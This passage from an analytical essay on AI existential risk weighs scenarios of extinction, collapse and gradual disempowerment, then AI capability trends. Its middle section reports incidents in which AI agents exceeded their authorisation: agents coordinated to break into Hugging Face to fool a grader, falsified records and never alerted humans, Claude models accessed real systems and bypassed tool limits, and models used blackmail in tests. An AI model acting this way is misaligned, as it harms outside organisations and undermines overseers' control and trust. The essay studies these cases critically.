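Every possible omnicide fits somewhere in this scheme, since someone either intends to kill or doesn't. The scheme is therefore useful for checking whether a safety plan has missed something. For instance, a plan to stop terrorists would do nothing about the first story, and a perfectly obedient AI would not prevent the second. The scheme doesn't show how likely any class is.

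RAND studied whether anything would kill every last person, but only the last of the stories also clearly ends with nobody left alive. In the others, "most" or "almost all" people die, or it is unclear whether anyone survives. In the last story, people lose control long before they die, which is the order the Observatory expects. The starvation story is harder to compare with RAND's findings, because RAND did not study an economy that gradually stops feeding people.

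### Losing control gradually

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argue that humanity as a whole could lose its influence even if no AI sought power and each system did exactly what its owner asked. So this could happen even if developers learned to give AI the goals they intended.

Kulveit and his colleagues think economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people deliberately influence them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to do the work. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society that could manage without human labour.

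In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Companies supply goods such as coffee because people can pay for them, and most people can pay because they work. If AI did nearly all the work, much less money would reach workers, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

Governments also need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government that was funded by taxes on AI companies and used AI to police its streets would depend on its citizens even less. In culture, ideologies that ruin their followers have usually died out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideologies.

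Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to give everyone an income, would make people dependent on a state that no longer needed them. The income would last only as long as the government chose to pay it.

People might foresee all this and still find it hard to stop. A company that requires human approval for every decision may lose customers to a faster rival, and a country that keeps humans in charge of its defences may fear a neighbour that doesn't. The companies and states that gained most from automation could also use their wealth to influence voters and lawmakers.

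In the milder version of this future, people remain comfortable but can no longer change society's direction. In the harsher version, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford to live. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also describes the harsher one, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses that leave people unable to meet their basic needs.

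The comparison with oil states supports the milder version much better than the harsh one. The Gulf monarchies give their citizens little political power but generous benefits. Kulveit and his colleagues could answer that even those rulers need human soldiers and officials, whereas a fully automated state would not. That is true, but the harsh version then depends on a kind of state that nobody has yet observed.

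In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that in such scenarios each change makes the next one worse, and society slides into disaster with hardly any opposition and no reactions that slow the process. Jedlička expects people to act on what they believe AI will do to them, much as worried customers can ruin a sound bank by all withdrawing their money. Political movements might therefore fight over AI well before it could replace most workers.

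This criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and his colleagues do discuss resistance and argue that AI could help states predict and suppress it. But a state could do so only after automating its police. Before then, workers could still strike and vote, so a smooth slide looks unlikely. The alternative isn't necessarily safer, though. Jedlička himself thinks that some of the most serious disruption could come from people's reactions to the prospect of advanced AI, and the war between companies and governments in Critch and Tsimerman's third story begins with a political fight over robots.

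### Could people stop it along the way?

All these routes involve many steps, which some critics find reassuring. In 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that AI would have to pass a series of visible checkpoints before it could wipe us out, and that people could intervene at each one. They say one species drives another to extinction by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and consider each in turn.

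Some argue that AI does not compete with us for resources, because we supply all of its resources. People mine the metals, make the chips and run the power stations. A superintelligence would understand this and want to keep us alive, just as we have reason to keep the plants that make our oxygen. It could do without us only if the whole economy were automated, but robots have been improving much more slowly than software. To hunt us, it would need control of weapons of mass destruction, which governments can refuse to give it. People can also limit AI's damage to the environment, because they decide how many data centres to build.

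Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. A superintelligence would have to pass several distinct checkpoints before it could threaten humanity.
2. These include building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and being unable to shut it down.
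3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.

The argument concludes that people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions. Swoboda and colleagues think it is weak for every checkpoint after the first, because by then the superintelligence exists and could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and store copies of itself in many places. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice if an AI tried to exterminate them, and would turn off the computers. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence would expect this and prepare for it.

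They are probably right about the off switch, but they dismiss our usefulness too quickly. An AI with money and stolen passwords still needs someone to mine copper and repair power stations. Until robots can do that work, an AI that killed everyone would soon stop running. RAND's team independently listed survival without human maintainers as a requirement for extinction. An AI would therefore have a reason to keep people alive, but it wouldn't need to leave them in charge, and it might even do better with a large, obedient workforce. The point that Richards and colleagues make about dependence is a good argument against early extinction, but it does little to rule out loss of control.

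The remaining checkpoint is the decision whether to build a superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues quote Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer, "don't build one," and consider this decision the most promising place to intervene. Intervening here works only if people recognise a dangerous system in time and agree not to build it.

It may be difficult to recognise when AI becomes capable of causing humanity to lose control. Swoboda and colleagues note that AI models have developed abilities their developers didn't predict, and that methods for looking inside a model can produce convincing but false explanations. Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged the systems of the time incapable of causing such a loss of control. AI would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, escaping oversight and resisting shutdown. An AI that was good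 at hiding its actions would also be good at hiding that it had gained these abilities.

Agreement may be even harder. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models in 2023, no leading lab joined. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that these companies would stop later, with more money at stake. This is decent evidence about voluntary pauses, but it does not show what governments would do after a frightening accident. But governments would need time to act, and in fast scenarios such as *AI 2027* the decisive choice comes within a few years.

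Gradual disempowerment is the easiest route to see, because people openly decide to let software approve loans or draft laws. It is also the hardest to stop at any single decision, because each one may save money and work well. The harm comes from all the decisions together, so it is unclear which one people should refuse.

### Extinction, collapse or loss of control

Of these routes, loss of control has the strongest support. It doesn't require killing people in every remote village, and it could happen while machines still needed human workers. An AI might take control by force or persuasion, or people might hand it over through many profitable decisions. It is hard to show that the loss would be permanent, since people have recovered from conquest and dictatorship before. But they had bargaining power because their rulers needed them, and people would lose that power if machines could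 do all the work.

A temporary collapse is also plausible and might not require a superintelligence. An engineered disease, or a war escalated by automated weapons, could cause one. There is much less reason to expect a permanent collapse. Survivors would presumably try to rebuild, and nothing in these scenarios explains why they would always fail, unless something more powerful was stopping them, in which case they would also have lost control.

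Sudden extinction is the least convincing outcome, though RAND could not exclude it. Extinction is more plausible later, as a result of people losing control of AI. An AI that ran its own mines, factories and power stations, and that nobody could overrule, would not have to kill everyone quickly or in secret. It would still need a reason to kill them, or a use for the land and energy that keep people alive.

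## What does the behaviour of today's AI systems show?

In January 2025 Timothy Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation, never released, with Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether AI would kill everyone. Gowers's main argument was that an AI could want to kill us only if it had wants, and it was not clear that AI had any. He now thinks his arguments at the time were "layer-1" arguments, the ones that come to mind first and that people who have studied the subject answered long ago. By October 2026 he had dropped the argument about wants, largely because of what AI agents had done that summer.

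### What it means for an AI to want something

Other people still make the argument. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, argues that we imagine AI rising against us because we credit it with human emotions and drives that machines don't have. A writer on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2025) similarly complained that treating computer systems as agents "substitutes metaphor for mechanism".

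Gowers avoids the objection by defining his terms. Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, quotes him as meaning only "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", where the aims come from training. This doesn't require the system to feel anything. Cheung compares it to seeing a cat scratch at the door and saying that it wants to come in. A purely mechanical system can also want things in this sense. The chess engine Stockfish only does arithmetic, but the best way to predict its next move is still to assume that it is trying to win.

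According to Cheung, Gowers then splits the chance of extinction by AI into three parts:

P(doom) = P(W) × P(K given W) × P(A given K and W)

Here W stands for AI having wants of any kind, K for AI wanting us dead, and A for AI being able to kill us. Gowers puts P(W) at "basically 100%". His definition makes that figure easy to accept but also less alarming. A chess program has wants in this sense, yet it will do nothing to stop you from clearing the board. The danger depends on whether an AI's aims lead it to act outside its task and against its instructions, and whether they last after the task is over. An AI could also want to kill us as a means to some other aim, as instrumental convergence suggests, so K does not require malice.

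### The break-in at Hugging Face

Gowers's main evidence is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August by METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked.

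OpenAI had been testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer security exercises. In each exercise, an agent must break into a practice target through one particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the exercises are unintentionally impossible. From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some agents stuck on impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave one another messages. About 1,200 agents ended up on the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model", and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

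At first it looked as if the agents had simply wanted to steal the answers, which is how The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarised OpenAI's initial report. But METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours. They thought that an automated grader would check how they had got them, so they wanted to learn how the grader worked in order to fool it. METR had an AI label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several:

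| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the grader or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computer systems or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, but it did establish that the agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to defeat, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

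The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another admitted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But one agent decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, on the grounds that it would manipulate a real person, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. Still, over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began joined in. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

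Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing by running experiments that were likely to ruin their attempt but might help the others. They sometimes did this after heavy pressure from agents that had taken charge. This behaviour does not fit well with the view that every AI will try to preserve itself. It is easier to explain if the agents aimed to beat the test and could pursue that aim through other copies of themselves.

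METR also looked for deception and found that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in falsifying the records of what they had done. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents successfully tried this on a small scale. They were nearly always trying to deceive the automated grader, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to avoid being noticed by people. This is only partly reassuring, because the investigators had too much material to read themselves and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search it. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

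### Incidents involving Claude

Anthropic's AI model, Claude, has behaved in similar ways to OpenAI's models. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action. Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that was behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal effects and were much less serious than incidents it had reported earlier. Even so, the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

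Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the more serious cases, four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but the exercises had been set up wrongly and were connected to the internet.

Claude's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation seems like a good excuse, so Anthropic tested that explanation. Researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, and gave it to Claude Mythos 5. The model acknowledged that real harm was now more likely and attacked anyway. However, Anthropic found that in all four incidents Claude had stuck to the exercise it was given, had never tried to hide evidence, and had sometimes tried to stop.

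### How often models misbehave

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated first pass picked out, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad. These searches can miss incidents, as an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four because it left out some tests that had internet access. Still, serious incidents are a tiny fraction of what Claude does.

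*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings about an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, supports the same conclusion. Through monitoring, Anthropic found that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 outputs and was clearly dishonest in fewer than two in a million. It found no long-running strategic deception. In one set of coding tests, evaluators wrote the start of the model's response, and the model then behaved destructively 18 to 25% of the time, compared with 40 to 48% for the older Opus 4.6.

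Behaviour varies a lot around these low averages. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a security exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Most of the 481 million transcripts presumably gave Claude neither a reason nor an opportunity to break the rules. They show that current models mostly behave as intended, but they are weaker evidence of how models behave when breaking the rules would help them finish a difficult task. Even a low rate can also produce many cases, since one in 10,000 of a billion outputs would be 100,000.

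### Early warning or ordinary failure

People who expect catastrophe see the behaviour of today's systems as the start of what they predicted. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes swarms of agents that cheated together, acquired resources, chose leaders and sacrificed themselves for the group. On this reading, training models to get high scores produced models that pursue scores even when told not to. The agents collected login details and access to computers because these are useful for almost anything, and they did limited damage because they were not yet capable of more.

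The other reading is that companies built bad tests. OpenAI gave extremely persistent agents impossible exercises and failed to keep them apart. Anthropic's exercises were connected to the internet by mistake, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stresses that no model had decided to break out. Engineers can fix these faults. Someone who accepts Pinker's distinction between AI safety and AI doom can want much better containment without expecting AI to exterminate anyone.

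A more suspicious version of this reading is that companies benefit from frightening stories. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) points out that OpenAI published a well-known story about GPT-4 without mentioning how much humans had prompted and helped the model, and calls such stories the best advertising money can't buy. This is a good reason to distrust companies' anecdotes, but it doesn't explain the Hugging Face attack well, because outside investigators saw the agents' reasoning and confirmed that the instructions allowed only the intended method.

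Bad engineering explains how the agents got out, but not why so many carried on after writing that they shouldn't. The incidents are therefore evidence for the premise that training does not reliably give AI the goals its makers want. Cashmore's reply also fails, because the agents pursued aims with great persistence whether or not they had emotions. There is much less evidence that they wanted lasting power. The agents passed their notes to successors, so a project could outlive the agent that started it, but nearly all the projects METR described were about beating a test.

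The agents were also often incompetent. They spent days trying to defeat an imaginary check, and one announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that this gap between agents' capability and their reliability protects us from an AI takeover for now, but he does not expect the gap to last for ever.

If the engineering reading is right, repairs should keep working, and incidents should become rarer, happen mostly in badly designed tests, and never involve an aim that lasts beyond the task. There is already one encouraging case. In earlier experiments with invented scenarios, some models resorted to blackmail. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic traced this to online text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and says that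 newer models no longer do it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a monitor the company has built that blocks attempts to escape from a test and alerts a human.

If the pessimists are right, repairs should mostly remove the behaviour that developers have already noticed, while more capable models find other ways to misbehave. They can cite later case studies by Anthropic in which agents altered records and hid a change to some code. They can also cite OpenAI's first repair. Agents had gained control of an internal system in June. In early July OpenAI fixed the flaw, erased the messages the agents had left there and restarted its tests, but the agents were communicating again the next day.

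Fewer incidents would not settle the argument. In the *AI 2027* scenario, which Pinker quotes to mock it, a superintelligent AI waits until "it looks like alignment was solved" before it kills everyone. Pessimists who count misbehaviour as evidence for their view, and good behaviour as evidence that the AI is waiting, make that view impossible to test unless they say what else they expect to see.

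Developers could test the engineering reading by rerunning the Hugging Face tests with only exercises that can be solved and an easy way to report problems to a human. If the cheating stopped, that would support the reading. They could also watch what agents do after passing a test. An agent would be much more worrying than any in METR's report if it kept collecting login details after it had no further use for them, or if it behaved well under observation and badly when it had good reason to think that nobody was watching. And if developers trained a model to stop one kind of cheating, they could check whether the cheating also stopped in situations unlike those in the training.

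METR wants independent researchers to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and how training produced them. Its agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

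## Will AI go far beyond human ability?

Anyone who is certain that machines will never surpass us may be overrating humanity too. In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, described a "heads in the sand" objection to the idea that machines could think. It holds that thinking machines would be dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they are impossible. Turing wrote that few people put it so openly but that it affects most of us who think about the subject. He said we like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and that intellectuals are especially prone to this because they value thinking so highly. He didn't consider the argument worth refuting, and suggested that people drawn to it needed consolation.

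Turing explained why people might want AI to have a limit near human ability, but such a limit could still exist. To find out, we have to look at what intelligence is and how AI has progressed.

### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, annoyed by Steven Pinker's social media posts about AI, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined, calling such debates a spectator sport, and wrote an open letter instead. He added that rationalists who want to bet should bet on verifiable predictions, not on an audience vote.

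Pinker's first argument, which Alexander quotes in full, is that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a quantity, putting animals, dull humans, clever humans and AI on one scale and extending it to a superintelligence that knows everything. Pinker thinks that any intelligent system is a mechanism "good at solving some problems but not others". Robbins, who scored the exchange in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, raised the same doubt by asking "Smarter at what?" Pinker adds that an intelligent system is limited by what it knows about the world, which it can find out only by observation and experiment. This argument is separate from his better-known one that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate.

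Alexander replies that his argument doesn't depend on anything so philosophical. He says GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point AI will surpass humans. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a compelling reason to expect this at any particular point, including "just before the AI reaches human level".

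Alexander also defends the idea of general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. He cites studies that found something similar in rats, primates and birds. He says AI models show the pattern too, because the ones that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills.

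This is good evidence that AI is more than a collection of unrelated tricks, but weaker evidence that its ability is a single quantity we can extrapolate. Each generation of models has had more computing power and more data of nearly every kind, so we would expect most of its abilities to rise together. A computer from 2020 beats one from 1990 at both spreadsheets and video games, but we don't conclude from this that computers have a general factor of cleverness. Models of the same generation also differ somewhat in what they do best. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* uses an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record in mathematics, but lost by 164 to 167 on software.

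Lewis (2026) further supports Pinker in *General capability*, arguing that AI capability has no proper scale. One extra degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature, but nobody has a unit of AI capability that works like this. Whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" can therefore depend on what one measures. Alexander's basic argument that AI will pass us still needs only a ranking, in which later models are better than earlier ones and eventually better than people. But a ranking can't show when AI will pass us or by how much, and a superintelligence would have to be far beyond us.

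There is some reason to expect AI to go far beyond human ability. MIRI points out that in Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. Human ability wasn't a natural stopping point in Go, and it would be odd if it were one in general. Data centres don't share the human brain's physical limits, such as having to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts.

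Go is an unusually favourable case, though, because its rules completely describe its world. A program can learn by playing itself millions of times, but real events such as elections can't be rerun for practice. How far AI can exceed human ability also depends on the task. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could only draw. Pinker is right that "more intelligent" doesn't mean better at everything by the same amount, and Alexander is right that this gives no reason to expect a general limit near human ability.

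Alexander has also predicted AI's progress better than Pinker has. In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus noted that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't reliably add one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that bigger models would overcome such failures, and by his account Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker complained that AI couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Since then, Alexander writes, an unreleased OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander chose examples that favour his side, but they do show that Pinker underestimated how far the same approach would go. They don't show that Pinker was wrong to call intelligence a mechanism, since he could be right about what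 intelligence is and still badly misjudge how powerful the next AI will be.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, the group that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, deals with the lack of a scale by using human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

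P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a human expert, and b is how steeply the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The AI's "50% time horizon", h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If b is 1, the AI has a one in five chance of completing a task four times as long as its horizon.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, 2025) reported that this horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. It now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, and models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

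How soon AI could do month-long tasks depends on the doubling time. A working month is about 167 hours, so going from 8-hour tasks to month-long ones is roughly a 21-fold increase, or about 4.4 doublings. That would take 31 months at one doubling every seven months, but 18 months at one every four.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed to reach 167 hours | Time at 7 months each | Time at 4 months each |
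|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 4.4 | 31 months | 18 months |
| 40 hours | 2.1 | 14 months | 8 months |

Starting from 40-hour tasks in November 2026, AI would reach month-long tasks in mid-2027 at the fast rate or early 2028 at the slow one. METR (2026) noted in a January review of the method's limitations that the original long-run trend had pointed to 2030.

Both calculations assume that growth continues at a steady rate. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, put growth at ten times a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from scores, and couldn't keep doing so once that spending made up a large part of the budget. A doubling every 3.6 months is still ten times a year, so the slowdown had not begun by November.

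Equal multiples of task length may not be equally hard steps for AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This weakens any trend that runs straight through the 2-to-30-minute range. It doesn't explain the fast growth of 2026, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes.

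The individual figures are also very rough. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over twenty. Long tasks are expensive to build, and METR (2026) had only 31 that took people eight hours or more, even after it enlarged its collection in January. The latest update added much longer ones.

A horizon of a week doesn't mean that AI can replace an employee for a week, though this is the most common misreading. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who use the graph to predict that AI will soon replace much of the professional workforce, and METR also warns against this misreading. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so they resemble what a new freelancer could do in the time, without an experienced employee's knowledge of the project and the people. AI also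 fails half its attempts at tasks as long as its horizon. Horizons differ between kinds of work too. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software, and it put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Irving John Good's intelligence explosion requires AI to improve AI. The best evidence on whether this has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half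 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain this. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Both that guess and the main estimate are uncertain. Different ways of analysing the tests put the main estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

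*Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) says simply that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where a developer can check automatically whether a model has succeeded. Nobody has shown that the same acceleration applies to messier work.

People also quote the figure that Anthropic's staff now add eight times as much code a day as they did between 2021 and 2024. In a July analysis, METR (2026) points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. On one standard economic formula, if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, total output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Output more than doubled under every formula METR tried, assuming that each line of code is as useful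 as before.

A doubling of speed is a large effect, but it isn't yet an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement speeds up the next by enough to make up for the problems getting harder. If AI assistance doubled the pace once and then added nothing more, progress would stay twice as fast but wouldn't keep accelerating. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is some reason to think the speed-up may continue, but a year is a short time to see whether each improvement is speeding up the next.

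These figures also help in judging *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote in April 2025 for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI overtakes the best human programmers early in 2027, becomes superintelligent around the end of that year, and kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker, writing in late November, noted that 2027 was about six weeks away. He also reported that its authors had considered 2027 the most likely year when they published, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. If AI did not advance this far in 2027, that would count against the scenario but would not refute their whole forecast.

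AI has already fallen behind some of the scenario's early dates. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread, noted that in the scenario the best score on a standard test of software repair reaches 85% by the end of August 2025. The actual score that month was 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario appeared, or about half the predicted gain. GPT-5 could complete 25-minute tasks with 80% reliability, while the scenario's curve had AI reaching four-hour tasks by the end of that year.

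The scenario has done better on research speed. In it, AI makes algorithmic research 50% faster by early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. METR's figure for Anthropic falls between the two, though it measures something slightly different, how quickly models improve. So *AI 2027* was too early on those milestones but has so far been roughly right that AI would accelerate its own development. The later dates are much less certain. METR notes that the AI Futures Project's own model puts the first fully automated coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050 depending on one parameter, and there is little data on its value.

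### Mathematics and judgment

The clearest case of AI passing human experts is mathematics. A few years ago people mocked the best models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that by December 2026, AI systems and people relying heavily on them had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. One was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that is arguably the most famous problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November with the company's internal models.

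On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. The results cover 90 of what AI systems rank as the top 500 open problems in mathematics. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which take persistence more than insight to find. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at between $100 and $1,000 per result. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved about 6% of them, a remarkable rate for problems that people had failed to solve.

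Turing's intellectuals could once have claimed that only people can do deep mathematics. These results rule out that way of overrating humans. But in mathematics, as in Go, a machine can make a lot of progress without observing the world. A computer can also check formal proofs, which gives developers a clear signal for training. The results therefore don't refute Pinker's point about observation and experiment.

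AI does much worse on tasks that can't be marked automatically. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published METR's latest measurements on 20 November, which include some tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index.

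This limit may not be permanent. Alexander can fairly say that critics have named many things AI couldn't do, and that later models usually did them. But the reason to expect slow progress is stronger here than usual, because reinforcement learning needs a score, and it may take years to learn whether a research direction was good. If AI's judgment improves along with its other skills anyway, the difficulty of scoring judgment will matter less than it now seems to.

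### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case for limits to AI's ability in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, powerful technologies that transformed society over decades, and they expect people to stay in control of AI as they did with the other two.

They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and getting people to change how they work. The last step is slow. Factory owners gained little from just replacing the steam engine with an electric motor. They had to redesign the building and retrain the workers, which took about forty years. Hospitals, courts and banks have further reasons to move slowly, because mistakes there can do serious harm and regulators want evidence.

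Narayanan and Kapoor also answer Alexander's challenge to say where the ceiling is. They think it depends on the task, and that on some important tasks it is close to where trained people already are. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than skilled teams with simple tools at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because much of what decides an election is noise and people are stubborn. More thinking can't remove either obstacle, so even an AI that could prove any theorem might be only slightly better than a good forecaster at predicting who will win.

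The time that experiments take is another limit. If a drug takes two years to show whether it prevents a disease, an AI that designs a thousand candidates a day still has to wait two years. MIRI expects a superintelligence to avoid some of this delay through better planning and faster experiments. It probably could for some questions, but intelligence can only partly reduce the time spent waiting for results.

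Recent evidence is largely consistent with this view. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects that people who understood the new ideas would find some, as they have with earlier mathematics. In computer security, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that the number of known software flaws was rising much faster than the number attackers had exploited. Finding flaws has sped up more than some of the further steps needed to cause harm with them.

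The view is weaker in two cases. Companies that use their own AI to build AI don't have to wait for hospitals or regulators, and adoption at Anthropic has been fast. An AI acting against instructions can also have effects without anyone choosing to adopt it. For example, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission.

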